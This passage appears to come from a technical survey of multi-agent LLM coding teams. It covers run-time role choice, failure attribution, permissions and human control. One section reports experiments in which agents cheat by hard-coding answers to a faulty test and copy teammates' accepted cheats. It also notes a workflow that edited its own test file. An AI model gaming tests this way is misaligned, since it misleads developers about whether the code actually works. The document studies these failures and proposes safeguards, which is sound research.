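### Predicting what a new role will do

A developer can try out a fixed role before relying on it. Suppose a tester agent misses a serious bug in a share p of tasks. The chance that it gets through n trial tasks without missing one is

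(1 − p)^n.

A tester agent that fails on 10% of tasks would get through 30 without a failure only 4% of the time, so one that does is probably more reliable than that. A role that a model has just written for one task has no past results to judge it by. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina's March experiment on role choice, 54% of the role names in teams of 64 appeared exactly once. The developer can test the model that writes the roles, but that only shows how good its roles are on average.

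Choosing a team at run time also adds a step that can fail. AgentVerse's recruiter, for example, must list a set number of agents in a set format. *MASLab* (2025) identifies this step as a source of errors and examines AgentVerse running on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. Formatting errors that left the team without a final answer made up 53% of the failures on the MMLU-Pro benchmark and 57% on MATH. These rates are close to a worst case, because the researchers picked an outlier to study and newer models follow formats better.

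InfoQ's *The Self-Building Agent*, published in July 2026, describes a small coding experiment that compared a flexible order of work with a fixed one. The experimenters had a coding assistant read the documentation of LangChain4j, a Java toolkit for building agent systems, and design two teams. The first had a supervisor and four agents to explore the code, plan changes, make them and run the result. The supervisor decided at run time which agent to call and what to tell it. The second team followed a fixed workflow of five steps, with review loops for planning and for running the code.

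Each team had to repair a small calculator class with four faulty methods. Both finished with all 11 tests passing, but the workflow team took about two minutes and the supervisor team more than six. The experimenters say the supervisor team was slower because the supervisor had to work out every call. They report only one timed run of each team on a toy problem, so the exact ratio means little. Both teams also had preset roles, so the experiment doesn't measure how much work choosing roles would add.

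The supervisor failed in an earlier attempt with the older model GPT-4o. One agent got stuck calling tools, and LangChain4j stopped it after 100 calls in a row. The same design worked with GPT-5 mini. The experimenters don't report trying the workflow with GPT-4o, so a fixed order of work might not have prevented the loop.

In both teams, a model wrote the roles before the task arrived, so a developer could read them once, test them and reuse them. This saves much of the writing without making the team unpredictable, but comparisons between hand-written and run-time roles tend to leave this option out.

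### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When a team fails, part of the developer's repair effort is working out which agent went wrong and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours finding these steps in 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their verdicts.

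Language models were at first poor at identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. The best methods that Zhang and colleagues tested identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

Newer methods are more accurate. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, start at the step where the failure became visible and trace the information it used back through the log. They also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model then judges which of them, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

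Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a second collection of failures with more complete logs. Both collections include teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for each task, as well as runs of Magentic-One, a team with fixed roles:

| Test | Per-task teams: right agent | Per-task teams: right step | Fixed roles: right agent | Fixed roles: right step |
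|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess, first collection | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, first collection | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, correct answer known | 67.1% | 30.6% | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, correct answer unknown | 58.8% | 24.7% | 61.5% | 26.4% |

In Liao and colleagues' results, the steps look easier to find in per-task teams, but those logs are shorter, so random guesses also succeed more often. One way to adjust for this is to calculate

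(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. For steps, the result is 0.38 for per-task teams and 0.30 for fixed roles. For agents, the order reverses, with 0.53 for per-task teams and 0.71 for fixed roles. Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between the two kinds of team.

Choosing roles at run time therefore doesn't seem to make failures much harder to trace, as long as the logs are complete. A bigger problem is that tracing is unreliable for every kind of team. Even at the best accuracy for finding the step that caused a failure, the developer is pointed to the wrong step half the time. Qi and colleagues conclude that the ability to build such systems has far outpaced the ability to diagnose their failures.

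The evidence on coding is thinner, because the teams in the table answered questions that involved browsing the web and reading files. Chen and colleagues included SWE-agent, a single coding agent whose parts they treated as separate components, and found the right component 63.6% of the time and the right step 29.6%. Who&When Pro, a much larger collection described in *ReCast* (2026), may help with other kinds of work. It has 12,326 failed runs from 15 frameworks. Its creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they knew the cause of each failure without asking experts.

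Blame also depends on what each agent was supposed to do. Suppose the programmer in a MetaGen team wrongly counts positions from one and an index checker approves the code. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the programmer is to blame because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker if catching that mistake was its job, because the run could still have recovered. The developer knows what a fixed checker's job was, but for a generated checker must first find the prompt that the Architect wrote for that run, which may not mention counting.

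In some coding failures, no single agent is at fault. When two correct pieces of code don't fit together, as often happened in the tests by Mediratta and colleagues, changing either piece might fix the problem. A single agent's failures were easier to trace, because 92% of them came from code that didn't do what the tests required. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) classified 1,440 failed checks on programs that teams had written from scratch. About 23% involved login and permission faults or knock-on failures, in which one agent's broken part makes another agent's correct work fail its checks.

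This tracing starts only after somebody notices a failure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines code from agent systems that runs and passes its tests but has security flaws, which produce no crash or error message to trace.

### Restricting agents whose jobs nobody knows yet

When roles are fixed in advance, a developer can approve each agent's tools once. In the InfoQ experiment, for example, the exploring agent had a tool for reading files, the implementing agent had an editor, and the executing agent could run code. The developer of a self-organised team can't set permissions for roles that don't exist yet, and must either give every agent the same access or let a model decide. In MetaGen, the Architect proposes each role's tools along with its prompt, and the filter for banned words can't check whether the role needs those tools.

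A practical compromise is to let the team invent its own roles but make each role use one of a few sets of permissions that the developer has written in advance. For example, reviewers might get read-only access and programmers might be able to edit source files, while no agent could change the tests.

Fixed roles alone don't provide this protection. The InfoQ workflow's summary lists changes to both the calculator and the test file. The test edits may have been harmless, but they make the 11 passing tests weaker evidence that the program was correct.

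### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Rules in a prompt restrict agents less than file permissions do, especially when agents can see others break the rules. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. For the odd-number function, such a test might expect 13 for [5, 8, 7, 1], where the right answer is 12. An agent could cheat by returning 13 for that one list and pass. Vaid instructed agents not to write special code for test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

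When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A developer could easily include it in a prompt without expecting any harm.

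Rejecting cheats reduced further cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Another agent then saw each cheat in the record, nearly always with its rejection, and in 59 of the 172 cases that agent cheated too. The agents may have learned from the record how to cheat, as well as what the system would tolerate.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label saying the system had accepted it. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The spread depended heavily on the task, though. In networks working on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

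It also depended on the model. Fourteen of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

All the workers in Vaid's study had the same job, and only one experiment added a reviewer, so the study can't show whether agents that choose their own roles cheat more than agents with fixed ones. Its warning applies to any team whose members read one another's work, including MetaGPT, whose agents share a pool of documents.

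Self-organised teams may still be more exposed to cheating, because their agents rely on seeing each other's finished work to divide up the tasks. Under the Sequential protocol, for example, later agents use finished work to help choose a role, and they would see a cheat in the same way. Teams that write their own tests will also get some of them wrong, creating the situation Vaid studied. Hiding all finished work would bring back duplicated effort, so it makes more sense to control what enters the shared record.

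Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Warnings also worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests testing whether it helps to remove rejected cheats from the record, and removing them seems a sensible precaution in the meantime.

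Starting a new session may also make further cheating less likely. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. The C compiler project started a new session for every task, though for other reasons.

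### Making a correction last

If a tester agent with a fixed prompt keeps missing a certain kind of bug, the developer can edit the prompt once and every later task benefits. If the system generates a tester for each task, an edit to that tester is lost when the task ends unless the system stores the role. To make a lasting change without stored roles, the developer has to edit the instructions for the model that writes the roles, which may affect roles that were working well.

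It's also harder to confirm that a correction worked. Suppose a fault appears in 20% of runs. By the formula for trial tasks, the developer would need 14 clean runs in a row before the chance of getting them with the fault still present fell below 5%. Fixed teams have this problem too, because models don't give the same answer every time. But a self-organised team may also choose different roles on the next run, so a clean run might only mean that the faulty role didn't appear. The developer can avoid this second problem by saving the roles from the failed run and testing the correction on a team with those roles.

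### How often fixed-role systems fail

These comparisons favour fixed roles, but people can write bad roles too. A 2025 study known as MAST sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. Its full collection covers more than 1,600 runs of seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a set of about 200 runs, 42% of the failures came from problems with the specification, such as ambiguous prompts and badly defined roles, 37% from agents working at cross purposes, and 21% from poor checking of the result.

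The largest group of failures therefore involves the text that should give the developer control. Rewriting that text isn't a complete remedy. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the MAST researchers tried clearer roles and better coordination, and found that these changes alone were not enough. Even with fixed roles, a developer can't tell from a system's design which of the 14 failure types is most likely to affect it.

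Failure rates can be high. Liao and colleagues cite a rate of 74.7% for HyperAgent, a coding team with fixed roles, on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of real bug reports. With no self-organised team to compare on the same tasks and model, that figure mostly shows that the benchmark was hard. Chen and colleagues' collection allows a rough comparison on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. CaptainAgent, which forms a team for each task, failed in 73 of 126 runs (58%), and Magentic-One, which has fixed roles, failed in 74 of 119 (62%). The two systems also differ in other ways, but these figures are no evidence that fixed roles prevent failure.

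Fixed teams may at least fail in more familiar ways. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) found that 48% of failures in AutoGen-Code, a multi-agent coding system, came from incorrect code, 34% from a bad division of the task and 17% from a limit on rounds. There were only 29 failures, but a developer who sees such a pattern knows what to work on first. Chen and colleagues found that decisive errors clustered in the early steps of hand-designed systems, when the agents planned the work, but were spread throughout the runs of per-task teams. But an early mistake in a plan may not become visible until much later, and their tracing method found only 8% of the earliest third of Magentic-One's decisive errors, compared with 52% of the latest third.

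### Ways to keep some control

A developer can fix the most important part of the team, as MetaGen does with its three-agent chain, and let the agents choose the rest. When MetaGen changes links between agents, it keeps at least one path to the final check. This guarantees that a check takes place, but not that the evaluator is any good.

A developer could also add an ability test to the simple checks that Wang and colleagues run on each generated role. For example, before a new index checker joins the team, the system could give it one function that counts from zero and one that counts from one, and reject the checker if it fails to identify the wrong one. This takes two short model calls and would catch some roles that have the right title but can't do the job.

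A developer can cap spending by limiting the number of agents, the number of rounds and the output per agent. A team of at most five agents, working for at most three rounds and writing at most 4,000 tokens per agent in each round, can't write more than 5 · 3 · 4,000 = 60,000 tokens. Input needs its own limit, because agents also read one another's work. MetaGen caps the number of roles and rounds. It also penalises token use, but the penalty only influences later choices and can't stop a run that is already expensive.

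A good log includes what each agent read. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs from their logs but kept the outputs, the share of decisive steps they found fell from 30% to 19%. Removing the description of the team and its set-up lowered the share from 30% to 23%. With fixed roles, a developer can look up that description later, but a self-organised system has to save it for every run. MetaGen records the roles it generated, the agents it chose and the reason for each change. With complete logs, Chen and colleagues could also test their suspicions by restarting the system from a chosen step, which raised the share to 33%.

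Human approval is the most direct control, but it can use up the time that self-organisation saves. If a developer spends two minutes reading the new roles for each task, the reading for 200 tasks takes almost seven of the ten hours saved in the earlier example. It would take less time to approve a role only when the system is about to store it for reuse, and otherwise to approve specific actions, such as changing a test or merging code into the main program.

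Dochkina proposes a general scheme with three "rings" of control:

1. People alone decide the mission, the values and the agents' right to abstain from a task.
2. The system can propose changes to metrics, governance and audits, but people must approve them.
3. The system controls its own coordination settings, such as the size of batches, and tests alternatives against each other.

For a coding team, the first ring might contain the program's purpose and the second its tests and review rules. Dochkina calls the scheme a theoretical model and hasn't tried it on a working team.

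The third ring seems to conflict with her own experiment. The Sequential protocol did best there, and its order of turns was one of the few things the agents could not change. A system in charge of its own protocol might drop that order to save time. It would also judge its changes by the metrics in the second ring, so a faulty test could lead it to prefer whichever arrangement best exploited the fault. People would need to keep checking the metrics even if they never intervened in the third ring.

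### Which decisions the developer still makes

The table shows whether a developer still makes each of the five decisions about a team. "Partly" means the developer sets a limit or a default and the agents decide the rest.

| System | How many agents? | Which roles? | Who takes which task? | Who sees whose work? | When to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
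| Self-Organized Agents | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MegaAgent | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| MetaGen | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Sequential protocol | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| C compiler team | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor's planners and workers | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Manager for a single model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |

Every system lets agents decide at least part of how tasks are divided, but none gives them full control over who sees whose work. This makes sense because the best division depends on the task, while a rule about who sees whose work can stay the same for months. A developer who keeps control of that rule also keeps the main way to stop cheating or mistakes from spreading.

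Developers can probably keep most of the benefit while giving agents only partial autonomy. Three designs that limited what the agents could decide each did better than a freer design: the fixed order of turns in the March experiment, Cursor's two fixed roles, and the lead agent in the mixed teams of five.

None of these experiments handed over the five decisions one at a time on the same coding tasks, so they can't show how much each decision contributes. MetaGen's fixed chain might be limiting its performance, for instance, and no version without the chain has been published. But with the chain in place, its generated roles made only a small difference on HumanEval, so a developer who keeps the chain and the permissions fixed is unlikely to lose much.
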